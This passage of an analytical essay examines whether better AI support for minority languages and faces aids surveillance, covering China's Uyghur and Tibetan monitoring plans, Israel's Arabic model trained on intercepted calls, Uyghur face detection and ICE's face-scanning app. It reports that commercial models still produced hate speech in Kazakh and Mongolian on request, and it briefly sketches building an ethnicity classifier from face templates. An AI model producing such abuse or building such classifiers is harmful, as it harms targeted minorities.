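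That joke was in Chinese. A word list can block a name or slogan in any language, but only a person or program that understands the language can find criticism that avoids the obvious words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minority sends a million messages a day in its own language and 1,000 of them criticise the government. The state has 100 censors who know the language, each of whom can read 1,000 messages a day and always recognises criticism.

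| | Messages for people to read | Censors needed | Critical messages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software, random checks | 100,000 | 100 | about 100 |
| Poor software (flags 50% of critical messages and 10% of the rest) | about 100,400 | about 100 | 500 |
| Good software (flags 90% of critical messages and 2% of the rest) | about 20,900 | 21 | 900 |

Even the poor software lets the same staff find five times as many critics, so a language gap protects people well only while the software is nearly useless. A translation tool that still makes annoying mistakes may already be good enough for a censor.

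Law also describes an "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment censor themselves or use coded language, which leaves the software with fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Law writes about Chinese, but the problem is probably worse in a language with little text online.

### China's plans for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds that China's large commercial language models, including DeepSeek, work poorly in the country's minority languages. By official figures, China has 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans. Together they make up less than 2% of the population, and many do not speak or read their group's language, so companies have little to gain from building good models for these languages. As a result,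 the Chinese-language models behind online censorship cannot filter what millions of people post in them.

Ryan and colleagues do not estimate how many critical posts get past censors, and the number may be smaller than it seems. Chinese companies recruit human censors who know other languages. In 2025 DeepSeek also launched a government service platform in the border city of Khorgos that can understand and answer questions in Uyghur and Kazakh.

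The Chinese government has funded minority-language technology that companies did not provide. In 2019 and 2020, a government translation bureau developed voice recognition and speech translation for seven minority languages, and an official said the software "built bridges" between cultures. In June 2025, the Communist Party committee and city government in Lhasa, the Tibetan capital, announced a project to promote Tibetan language models, with the city's "long-term stability" among its stated goals.

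Interest in monitoring less common languages predates the current models. In 2014, a national funding body approved work on a database of Chinese dialects "for national security", according to Beijing Language and Culture University's *面向国家安全的汉语方言大数据库建设研究* (2018). Researchers in Kunming described a deep learning approach in *Monitoring method of public opinion in minor languages using deep learning* (Song and Lai, 2021).

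The most explicit plans come from the National Key Laboratory of Ethnic Language Intelligent Analysis and Security Governance, which the Ministry of Education set up at Minzu University of China in Beijing in 2023. Its researchers develop large language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and one of their main aims is to use the models to analyse public opinion. On their website, they warn that people "with ulterior motives" spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity, and they call monitoring vital to national stability.

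The laboratory wants to build what it calls a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". The software would collect posts from minority regions, group them by topic and combine text, pictures, emoticons and video to work out how people feel. It would pick out keywords, write summaries and mark the words, images or stretches of audio that express the sentiment. Officials would see which topics were spreading and get early warnings. The laboratory has organised six regional universities into a consortium to gather the language data.

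Most of this is still an aim. The laboratory says it has built large knowledge bases for more than ten minority languages, but it describes the platform in the future tense. Ryan and colleagues say in their summary that China is "in some cases already testing" AI analysis of public opinion in minority languages, but their chapter on the subject describes no test, only grants, research projects and plans. A second centre at Minzu University has received state money for a system to monitor minority opinion and for tracking topics across Tibetan and Chinese, but a grant does not show that the police use the results. The laboratory's website is good evidence of what it intends, but the chapter does not link any arrest or deleted post to the laboratory's work. Ryan and colleagues warn, however, that China's secrecy makes their evidence "necessarily partial".

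The laboratory also wants to analyse posts from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and describes the same methods for them as for minority regions at home. Many of the minority languages are also spoken outside China. Kazakhstan has 13 million Kazakh speakers, more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and there are Tibetan communities in India and Nepal. A model that processes Uyghur well can also be used on posts by Uyghurs who have left China for Turkey, beyond the reach of Chinese police cameras.

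Other Chinese researchers have similar ambitions. A 2022 white paper from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence described language barriers as an obstacle to counterterrorism and to "maintaining stability" in China and neighbouring countries. Zhang Huaping of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who earlier worked on minority-language processing to support the crackdown in Xinjiang, now develops opinion monitoring for Belt and Road countries. Tianjin University's Multilingual Public Opinion Big Data and Intelligent Translation Center says it monitors political and social developments in the Global South in real time.

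By November 2026, the gap had not closed in consumer products. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026), a prize-winning student essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the models tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. The essay concludes that the state has made progress with minority languages but that commercial models have not yet benefited. The test suggests that a model's safeguards can fail in a language even when the model can write in it. Such a failure may allow criticism of the government, but it also allows abuse of Kazakhs and Mongolians.

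The state now has more reason to close the gap. Its Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents from teaching children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. It requires that banned content be deleted and reported, and that local governments improve their early warning systems. It also promotes digitising minority languages. Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could enforce such a broad law at scale, but that the technology cannot yet fully meet the law's demands.

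### DeepZang, a Tibetan model for everyday use

Other Tibetan-language tools look more like ordinary inclusion projects. In December 2025, Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) reported that China had announced a Tibetan language model that still needed official registration. In March 2026, the company Choknor launched another, DeepZang, in Lhasa. It chats, translates and transcribes speech in Tibetan, Chinese and English.

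Like supporters of equal accuracy, Choknor's founder, Tenzin Norbu, wants "people of all ethnic groups" to benefit equally from digital technology. According to China Daily's *DeepZang empowers Xizang public services* (2026), the company has collected nearly 70 million matched pieces of text for translation and more than 30,500 hours of speech in the three major Tibetan dialects. Its model, DeepZang, has almost 400,000 users. One translator said a document that used to take three people 40 minutes now takes one person just over 20. Doctors from other parts of China use DeepZang to talk to Tibetan herders.

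The company also plans to move into government work. Global Times' *China's first Tibetan-language LLM DeepZang upgraded for applications including grassroots governance* (2026) lists local administration alongside healthcare, education and tourism as intended uses. The article does not explain what "grassroots governance" involves, which could be helping herders fill in forms or helping officials track herders' opinions.

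The International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, tested DeepZang by asking political questions in Tibetan. The app's answers stated that Tibet had been part of China since ancient times and accused the Dalai Lama of betraying the motherland. When users asked about the Tibetan national anthem or about people who had set themselves on fire in protest, they got a response telling them to ask for "legally compliant content". To refuse these questions, the software must detect politically sensitive subjects in Tibetan, which a system for monitoring messages would also need to do.

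This doesn't show that anyone uses DeepZang to monitor people. The state media outlets China Daily and Global Times mention no such use, although they would be unlikely to report it. The International Campaign for Tibet describes the app as a propaganda tool and does not report that anyone has used it to inform on users. But someone who asks DeepZang about the Dalai Lama sends the question to a company that must obey Chinese law, which carries a different risk from asking a friend.

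A Tibetan keyboard could reveal even more. Global Times' *China unveils first multilingual, multimodal AI input method for Tibetan language* (2026) reported that a state laboratory at Qinghai Normal University unveiled an input method in September 2026 that accepts typing, speech and images in three major dialects. It synchronises users' personal dictionaries across devices through a single account. A keyboard handles each message before a messaging app can encrypt it, so a dishonest operator could read private conversations. Global Times does not report what data the laboratory keeps.

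### Israel's model of spoken Arabic

Unit 8200, the cyber warfare unit of Israeli military intelligence, had an enormous amount of Arabic data but no language model that understood everyday Arabic well enough. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, based on a March 2025 investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call and the Guardian, cites three Israeli security sources who confirmed that the unit was training a model on intercepted conversations from the occupied Palestinian territories.

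After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the army set up a team to see what such models could do for intelligence. In a public lecture in 2024, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said that OpenAI had refused to give the unit direct access to its model for use on an internal network. He also said that existing models could handle only standard Arabic, the language of news and literature, and not spoken dialects. The unit therefore decided to build a model based, he said, "on the dialects that hate us".

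Spoken Arabic is scarce online, but the unit had plenty of it. One source said it had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. A phone call in which someone asks a friend to come outside is worthless as intelligence, but a model can learn from it how people talk. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was taking highly personal information from people it did not suspect of anything in order "to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion". According to the Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation, the model also covers Lebanese dialects.

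The project made little progress until the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Unit 8200 then recruited reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not find out whether the army had begun to use it.

The unit's smaller language models already transcribed spoken Arabic, translated it into Hebrew and made it easy to search. Two sources said the army used the models to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that searched for words suggesting "troublemaking", and said the army had tried to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid.

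According to intelligence sources, these models led to many more arrests in the West Bank. Officers who knew no Arabic no longer had to wait for translations from the unit's language centres, and could choose suspects from a growing list for each town. One source said a commander sometimes simply "wants 100 arrests per month in his area". Several sources said even a vague suspicion could justify administrative detention, which lets the army hold someone without charge or trial for six months and then extend the term.

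The sources are anonymous and gave no arrest figures from before and after the models arrived. The war probably increased arrests by itself, so it is hard to say how much the software added. But by the sources' account, the need for translation had limited how many conversations an officer could examine, and the smaller models removed that limit, which could lead to more arrests.

The army did not answer the journalists' specific questions. Its spokesperson said only that professionals oversee the use of such tools through a rigorous process "to ensure maximum accuracy of the intelligence information". But Israeli intelligence sources said the main problem in the West Bank was the number of arrests the models made possible, rather than the models' accuracy.

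Later reports suggest that the Arabic model was at least finished. The New York Times article *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, April 2025) drew on interviews with nine senior Israeli and American security officials. It reported that Israel had developed an Arabic model for a chatbot that analyses text messages and social media posts, according to a summary in Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* describes another investigation, in which Unit 8200 sources said that Palestinian phone calls stored on Microsoft's cloud had helped the army prepare deadly airstrikes.

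In September 2026, the documentary *NAZA* made broader accusations. Its directors interviewed 24 people from the Israeli military or intelligence services, who say the army combined mass phone surveillance in Gaza with AI to choose people to kill (Al-Monitor, 2026, *In their words*). The army dismissed the film's claims (Arab News, 2026, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*). Security officials told the Israeli news site Ynet that algorithms help identify targets but that at least two people take part in approving each one (Ben Kimon, 2026, *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט*).

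Human approval offers little protection if people rarely question the software. Sources had earlier told +972 Magazine that soldiers treated the output of Lavender, a program that listed suspected militants in Gaza, "as if it were a human decision", although the program had a known error rate of 10%. None of this shows how much the new Arabic model contributed to any particular strike.

Uses outside the military may follow. An American organisation plans to use AI to detect incitement and antisemitism in Gaza's schools, according to Walla's *ה-AI יאזין לכל מילה* (2026). To follow what teachers and pupils say to each other, the software would have to understand Palestinian Arabic.

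### Who closed the gaps, and how long they lasted

In Israel, the army closed the gap itself with data it had taken without consent. +972 Magazine's account does not mention a fairness dataset, an inclusive speech corpus or a bias audit. The unit lacked expertise, which it got from reservists who had learned to build language models for technology companies. If Arabic speakers had refused to contribute recordings to a public project, it would not have changed the training set, which consisted of intercepted calls.

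The performance gap probably delayed the large model. Nearly a year passed between ChatGPT's release and the arrival of the reservists, and at least another nine months passed before training finished. But OpenAI's refusal and the lack of experts also contributed to the delay, so the performance gap can explain only part of those roughly two years. The unit's smaller models and human translators could read Palestinian conversations throughout that time.

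China's case is less clear. State laboratories are trying to close the gap with the declared aim of monitoring, and can draw on government money and shared university data. But Ryan and colleagues think earlier state support for minority-language AI laid the groundwork for this. Some of that work, such as the speech translation software of 2019 and 2020, was meant to help people communicate. Work that officials presented as inclusion therefore seems to have contributed to the monitoring projects, although the state paid for both and could have funded the monitoring directly.

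DeepZang comes closest to what critics of inclusion fear. A company set out to serve Tibetans, an underserved group, collected their speech in three dialects and released a product in a country that monitors them closely. If the police were found to be using DeepZang's model or recordings to search Tibetan conversations, inclusion would have led to surveillance. The state would still have had other ways to get that capability, including the Minzu laboratory's Tibetan models and the laboratory behind the keyboard.

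The delay in China has lasted longer than in Israel. Large language models became widely available in 2022, and four years later commercial ones still had weak safeguards in Kazakh and Mongolian. One possible reason for the longer delay is that Unit 8200 already had its training data, while Chinese developers have had to collect theirs in several small languages. But a language gap only makes it harder to monitor what people write or say. Throughout this period, Uyghurs in Xinjiang have lived with face recognition cameras, compulsory phone apps and police software that flags suspicious behaviour.

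### Whether open datasets make surveillance cheaper

A researcher who openly publishes data on a small language cannot choose who downloads it. Whether the data leads a hostile government to monitor the language's speakers depends on what a monitoring system costs and how much the government would pay for it. Suppose the system costs C to build, the dataset saves a share s of that cost, and the system is worth V to the government. The dataset changes the government's decision only if V lies between (1 − s)C and C. If the system costs $10 million and the dataset saves 40%, a government willing to pay $20 million would build it either way, and one willing to pay $3 million would not build it at all. Only governments willing to pay between $6 million and $10 million would build it because of the dataset.

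China and Israel are among the governments willing to pay the full cost. An open dataset could still save them time, but for Unit 8200 the saving would be tiny. In the invented example of a company that asked a people for 500 hours of speech, the recordings would contain about 4.5 million words if people spoke 150 words a minute. Unit 8200 reportedly used 100 billion words, about 22,000 times as many. Careful transcripts are more useful per word than raw phone calls, especially for testing a system, but they would make little difference to whether such an agency could build one. The danger is greater with a poorer government or a local police force that has a strong interest in one minority and a small budget.

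General-purpose open models may save developers more than datasets for small languages do, because most of the expensive training is already done. South-Central Minzu University, a state university in China, further trained the open model Qwen2 on material about ethnic policy to teach the official view of national unity. The resulting model is for political education rather than surveillance, and Qwen2 was not built to include minorities. But the example shows how a state institution can adapt an open model with a comparatively modest amount of text, and a security agency could do the same with Tibetan phone calls.

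Exiles' writing might also help a censor. Tibetans in India can discuss the Dalai Lama openly, so their websites contain the political language that censorship has removed from the internet in Tibet. According to Law, similar reasoning might lead Chinese censors to train on posts from Western platforms. But people inside China use different slang and codes, and in academic simulations, foreign data have not made up for what censorship removes. Law still advises dissidents on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the software does not learn their codes.

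Showing that someone built a surveillance system with an inclusion dataset would require evidence from inside the system, such as a procurement file, a technical paper or a leaked model that performs suspiciously well on the dataset's own sentences. Neither +972 Magazine nor Ryan and colleagues trace the systems they describe to such a dataset. Both were investigating what states do with the technology rather than where the training data came from, so they could have missed a dataset that made a minor contribution.

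### What speakers lose without the tools

The cost formula applies to clinics and schools as well as the police. If an open dataset makes a translation tool affordable for a local police force, it may do the same for a rural hospital, which usually has less money. Withholding the dataset would protect some people from the police but leave some patients unable to describe their symptoms.

Xinhua's *Xizang Story* (2026) describes elderly Tibetans using such technology to book medical appointments in Tibetan, and herders using it to dictate WeChat messages to their families. Xinhua is a state news agency and has reason to praise the technology, but these uses are believable. Dictation matters most to people who cannot write. It also exposes them to surveillance, because it turns their speech into text that a keyword filter can search.

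Poor AI support for a language may not keep its speakers hidden for long. If a Tibetan can get a quick answer from a chatbot only in Mandarin, she will probably write more Mandarin, which censors already read well. If the paper on the Hakka language is right about this effect, poor support gradually removes the protection it provides and also causes the language to lose speakers. China's Ethnic Unity Law adds to the shift toward Mandarin by requiring schools to teach mainly in it.

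Bad language technology can also put people at risk. Failed Architecture's *Israel's Flawed Translation Technologies Treat the Palestinian Body Like a Glitch* argues that digital controls on Palestinians depend on translation software, and reports that platforms filter Arabic posts under the pretext of technical errors or incitement. A mistranslated greeting can look like a threat. A better model makes it less likely that the army will detain someone in the West Bank on a vague suspicion, but more likely that soldiers will find a complaint the person really made.

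Some people are trying to get the benefits of better language models without relying on a government they fear. In *Algorithmic Palestine*, Hafez, Khalil and Hafez argue that algorithms could serve Palestinians if Palestinians had sovereignty over their data, language and models, as well as their land and lives. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, has published a book chapter on how surveillance has made the voice a means of profiling and control. Palestinians could build an excellent dialect model and keep it private, but Israel would still control the phone network.

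Exiled Tibetans have built their own language tools, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has in New Zealand. Geshe Lobsang Monlam, a monk in Dharamsala, India, leads a research centre that launched Monlam AI in 2023, three years before DeepZang. Monlam AI offers translation, speech tools and text recognition. According to the International Campaign for Tibet, its upgraded model reportedly outperformed Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Tibetan. Phayul's *Monlam AI Studio unveiled at 4th Manifest of Tibetan IT research outfit* (2026) reported a new product from the centre in November.

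China has blocked Monlam's tools, so people in Tibet have to rely on products that operate under Chinese law, while exiles can use a Tibetan model that Tibetans outside China control. On the Chinese social media app Douyin, some DeepZang users complained about bad translations and the high price and pointed to free Chinese alternatives such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Switching might save them money but would not give them more privacy from the state.

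## Whether better identification of faces and bodies leads to targeting

Tibetans can avoid a chatbot they distrust, but they cannot hide their faces from every street camera. Software can do two things with a captured face. Recognition compares it with stored faces to identify the person. Classification puts it in a category, such as Uyghur or not Uyghur, without needing to identify the person.

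An ethnicity classifier can therefore expose people whom a recogniser would miss because their photographs are not in its database. It could flag a Uyghur student on her first day in a new city, even if the police there had no record of her.

### How the same pictures can train both systems

Suppose a developer has several photographs of each of 10,000 people, each labelled with an identity number and an ethnic group. The developer uses the identity numbers to train a recogniser, which learns to produce similar templates for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The ethnic labels can help close a performance gap, as in Linghu and colleagues' method.

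To train a classifier, the developer makes the model predict the ethnic labels instead of the identity numbers. This can take little computation once a recogniser exists. If a template x is a list of 512 numbers, a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and outputs "Uyghur" if the total, w·x + b, is above zero. The developer has to find only the 512 weights and the constant, compared with millions of numbers in the recogniser. The method works if the templates contain information about ancestry. Many probably do, since recognisers tend to give two strangers from the same group a higher similarity score than two strangers from different groups.

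However, a method that recognises faces well may not classify them well by ethnicity. In *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built a dataset of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces and found that sparse sensing, which was effective for general face recognition, did not work for recognising ethnic groups. The result concerns only one method, but it suggests that somebody who wants an ethnicity classifier may have to build one deliberately.

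Equal accuracy is also a poor goal for this kind of classifier. Uyghurs are worse off when software built to identify them misses fewer of them, while a drop in false alarms directly benefits people from other groups.

### Chinese police searches for Uyghurs

In April 2019, the New York Times reported that Chinese police were using face recognition to look for Uyghurs far from their home region of Xinjiang. Extracts in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* mention its use in the wealthy eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou and the coastal province of Fujian. In the central city of Sanmenxia, a system ran 500,000 checks in one month on whether residents were Uyghurs. From 2018, almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions sought such technology. Police in Shaanxi province wanted a smart camera system that could identify "Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes".

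According to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), the software sorted people by whether they looked Uyghur, then marked the information of those who did and made it searchable. Police can use the classifier to pick Uyghurs out of a crowd and a face recogniser to name them. A recogniser that worked badly on Uyghur faces would make naming them harder, but an officer could still stop the person and ask for an identity card.

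In a city with few Uyghurs, even a fairly accurate classifier makes many mistakes. Suppose, with invented rates, that one in 1,000 of Sanmenxia's 500,000 checks was of a Uyghur, and that the software flagged 90% of Uyghurs and 1% of everyone else. It would have raised 450 correct alerts and about 5,000 wrong ones, so only 8% of its alerts would have been correct. If the vendor had cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the software would have raised about 500 wrong alerts, and 47% of its alerts would have been correct. Thousands fewer non-Uyghurs would have risked a police check, and officers would have had more time to check the Uyghurs it flagged.

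IPVM, a publication that investigates the video surveillance industry, published more evidence about the suppliers. Its *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a confidential test report from January 2018 that Huawei had left on its public website. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and storage, and Megvii, one of China's largest face recognition companies, supplied the software. Huawei tested dozens of the software's "basic functions", including a "Uyghur alert", which passed. The software also passed a test of whether it could determine a person's ethnicity. IPVM does not report how often the alert was right.

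Huawei deleted the test report after IPVM asked about it. The company said this was only a test with no real-world application, and later that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said its products were not designed to label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the test report on the record. China's foreign ministry called IPVM's report "purely slander". The denials are hard to reconcile with a function named after one ethnic group. But the test report does not record where the software was in use, so it cannot show that any police force had this product.

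There is other strong evidence that police use such software. IPVM identified a dozen Chinese police departments that used Uyghur detection, and found that China's three largest security camera makers, Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview, all offered it. Healy (2021) told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that government tenders specifically requiring Uyghur face detection were "commonplace".

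The reports contain less information about what happened to people after an alert. In Xinjiang, face recognition is one of several sources of suspicion. In CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, a March 2026 interview, Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described a police platform that combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants to give individuals risk scores. Police can detain people because of a pattern of behaviour rather than a specific crime, so a wrong score could harm a Uyghur as much as a correct one.

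Fairness work does not appear to have contributed to Uyghur detection. Police departments explicitly requested this capability, and Chinese companies competed to supply it. No account of these systems mentions an inclusive dataset or a bias audit. At least four companies offered or tested such functions, so one company's refusal would probably have changed little. Megvii's ethics committee also gives little reason for confidence. The company's share prospectus listed a Schneider Electric executive as a member, but he told IPVM that he had declined the invitation.

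Foreign pressure had some effect on the companies, though perhaps not on the police. The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei, and a Huawei vice president in Denmark resigned because he could not explain the alarms. The United States had already sanctioned Megvii in 2019 for its part in the repression of Uyghurs. The tested system ran on freely available chips from the American company Nvidia, and IPVM could not establish whether Nvidia knew of this use. Export limits on general-purpose chips would be a blunt way to prevent Uyghur detection, because they would affect many other uses.

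### Students' photographs and villagers' blood

Wang and colleagues' paper shows that academic research can serve the same purpose. Kirsty Needham reported for Reuters that the researchers recruited hundreds of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students from Dalian Minzu University to build their dataset. The Chinese government funded the study, which recommended face recognition for "border control, customs check, and public security". A researcher building an inclusive dataset to improve phone locks might collect very similar photographs, so a dataset's stated purpose and funder matter as much as its pictures.

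Curtin University in Australia, where one of the researchers worked, said he should have sought ethics approval. It asked the publisher, Wiley, to retract the paper. Wiley had warned readers about the data in September 2020, and a corrected version of its *Expression of Concern* (2024) added information from a third party. A retraction would not withdraw the photographs or any software trained on them.

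The published paper probably did not give police their first Uyghur detector. It appeared online in August 2018, and Megvii's software could already raise a Uyghur alert by the date on Huawei's test report, almost seven months earlier. Companies could still have used earlier drafts or related work, and the research may have helped later products.

Geneticists have faced similar questions about consent over DNA, which can also reveal a person's ancestry. Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020) reported a retraction that August, when dozens of papers were under scrutiny for ethical violations. Another retracted study used blood from 340 Uyghurs in Kashgar, in Xinjiang, to examine their genetic links to Uyghurs elsewhere. A third retracted paper had several co-authors with ties to China's public security authorities, including Tibet's. Its authors did not agree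 with the retraction.

One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article argued that minorities in China cannot freely consent to such research, and that journals should also require the consent of internationally recognised representatives. This would extend collective authority to people who have no independent government, but it might block medical research that Uyghurs want. For research that involves the police, that risk seems worth taking.

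This research is a poor example of AI that was improved to serve a group and then used to target it. The face dataset was built to study how to tell ethnic groups apart, and its makers named public security as one application from the beginning. It did include minorities whom earlier collections may have neglected, but the aim was not to serve them better.

### CloudWalk's agreement with Zimbabwe

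Zimbabwe comes closer to what critics of inclusion fear, because the same deal could improve a company's recognition of Black faces and supply a government with surveillance equipment. In March 2018, CloudWalk, a face recognition company in Guangzhou, announced a framework agreement with the Zimbabwean government. According to Marbridge Daily's *CloudWalk to Provide AI Tech and Equipment for Zimbabwe's Finance, Security Industries* (2018), the company was to supply AI technology and equipment for finance, public security and airports, in what would be the Chinese AI industry's first project in Africa.

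A framework agreement sets out what the parties intend to do, and later contracts normally settle the quantities and dates. In May 2018, *Facial recognition technology and privacy rights*, by the media freedom group MISA Zimbabwe, described the details of the government's recent agreements with China as "sketchy". Most of its information about CloudWalk came from the Chinese outlet Global Times. Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* reported that the project was moving forward, but relied on what a CloudWalk director had told Global Times.

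In Identity Week's *Chinese facial ID firm targets Africa*, the director, Yao Zhiqiang, says that CloudWalk was "lucky" to get the order on the Guangzhou government's recommendation. Zimbabwe's government had come with a larger plan that also covered infrastructure and biology, and Yao did not describe the country as looking for fairer AI.

The link to racial bias comes mainly from later accounts. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, describes companies like CloudWalk as entering markets such as Zimbabwe "purportedly" to improve their accuracy on darker skin, and mentions Buolamwini and Gebru's work in the same passage. But their audit, Gender Shades, appeared in February 2018, only weeks before CloudWalk announced its agreement, so it is unlikely to have prompted the agreement. Developers already knew about the problem, and a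 company that hoped to sell cameras across Africa had a commercial reason to solve it.

Before its 2018 election, Zimbabwe required voters to provide photographs, fingerprints, national identity numbers and home addresses for a new digital roll. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China's AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020) reports that officials told people they might be unable to vote if they didn't provide this information, and that the system increased fears of monitoring and intimidation. These voters were even less free to refuse than the people Google's contractors offered $5 for a face scan.

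It is much less certain that CloudWalk received the photographs. Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*, from June 2022, contradicts its own headline by beginning with the claim that the company is "getting nearer" to a database of all registered voters. Four years after the signing, it describes the agreement as an exchange in which China would build the infrastructure for face biometrics and get access to voters' digitised faces, which sounds like a plan still in progress.

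A voter roll alone would also not be ideal training data, because it typically contains only one photograph of each person. A model could learn from millions of single portraits to tell Zimbabwean strangers apart, which would reduce false positives. But it would need several pictures of the same person to learn which features of a face stay the same as the light, the angle and the person's age change. CloudWalk would have benefited much more if it had also had access to identity records or camera footage.

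The public record shows that the deal was announced, that the government had a database of faces, and that there was reportedly a plan to share it. There is no public evidence that CloudWalk's software became more accurate on Black faces, or that Zimbabwean police used it to find an opponent of the government. The deal is therefore far from proof that inclusion led to persecution, though the plan was alarming even if the parties never completed it.

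If the parties completed the exchange, a company closed the gap for profit, and the government supplied the data without asking the voters. The surveillance project would not have depended on an earlier effort to serve Zimbabweans better, because the government was to receive the equipment in return for the faces. Zimbabwe also had another supplier, Hikvision. In June 2018 the government confirmed that it would use face recognition donated by Hikvision at borders and airports, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe to use Hikvision facial recognition technology for border control*. If CloudWalk had withdrawn, Zimbabwe could probably still have had face recognition cameras, though perhaps with more errors.

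### American immigration agents' face-scanning app

The United States has used face recognition on the street before it was reliable. In spring 2025, the Department of Homeland Security launched an app called Mobile Fortify. Agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection point a phone at somebody's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. According to records described in WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street. By one estimate, ICE had used it more than 100,000 times, on citizens as well as immigrants.

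Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images. If an algorithm compared one face with all of these images, and each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, it would return about 1,200 wrong pictures. For an average of one wrong picture in ten searches, the chance of a false match would have to be about one in 12 billion. Real searches may cover only part of the collection, but the calculation shows why an app that can produce a likely candidate may be unable to prove who somebody is.

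People cannot opt out of a scan. In a November 2025 letter, a coalition led by EPIC (2025) asked ICE to stop using the app, noting that the government keeps data from every scan for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen. ICE therefore adds to its records even when the person it scans is in the country legally.

Agents used Mobile Fortify during Operation Metro Surge, which sent more than 3,000 agents to the Minneapolis area from December 2025. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that they made about 4,000 arrests, by the city's estimate, and that face recognition played an integral role. The article does not give the number of arrests that followed a scan. Agents often approach people without knowing their immigration status, so they also scan citizens, including relatives and neighbours of the people they are looking for.

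Gurmu and colleagues argue that Black migrants face a double risk, because agents scan them more often and the software makes more mistakes about them. More frequent scanning is a risk even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, since a group that agents scan five times as often will have five times as many false matches per person. Their claim that face recognition systems learn from data in which more than 80% of faces are light-skinned is less convincing. Gender Shades found roughly that proportion in two photograph collections, which is weak evidence about the data used to train this app.

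Better software would make some of the reported harm worse. Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed against DHS in July 2026 by three people who had observed immigration enforcement. They allege that DHS illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted traveller programmes, which speed up border and airport checks. If the allegations are true, the government identified the right people and punished them for watching its agents, and a more accurate app would have made that easier.

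Fairness work seems to have hindered Mobile Fortify rather than helped it. A 2023 DHS directive required the department to test its face recognition systems for bias. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet* reports that Illinois, which is suing over the app, links its spread to the department's rollback of such safeguards. WIRED reports that officials approved the app only after DHS had abandoned its own privacy rules. The government weakened its rules and went ahead without the usual scrutiny, which differs from what critics of audits worry about, that a good result will make face recognition acceptable.

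The face-scanning app has continued to spread without anyone having to close a performance gap first. In *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, Cox (2026) reported in June that ICE planned to give the app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Two weeks later, in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, Anderson (2026) found that some local police already had it.

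### Indigenous people at the border and in Minneapolis

An earlier American app harmed Indigenous people by failing to recognise them. In 2023, people who wanted to claim asylum at the Mexican border had to use CBP One, which compared their faces with their identity documents. AZ Luminaria's *Glitchy CBP One app turning volunteers into Geek Squad support* (2023) reported from Nogales that the app seemed unable to recognise many people with darker skin or Indigenous features, and that volunteers spent their time helping asylum seekers use it. The article described what was happening in the field but did not measure an error rate, and bad lighting or old phones may have caused some of the failures.

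A false negative did not protect these asylum seekers, who wanted the government to recognise them, and it could delay their chance to ask for safety. CBP One also checked each face against a terrorism and national security database, so a version that worked better on Indigenous faces would have helped people apply but also made them easier to screen. Most of them would probably still have chosen that version.

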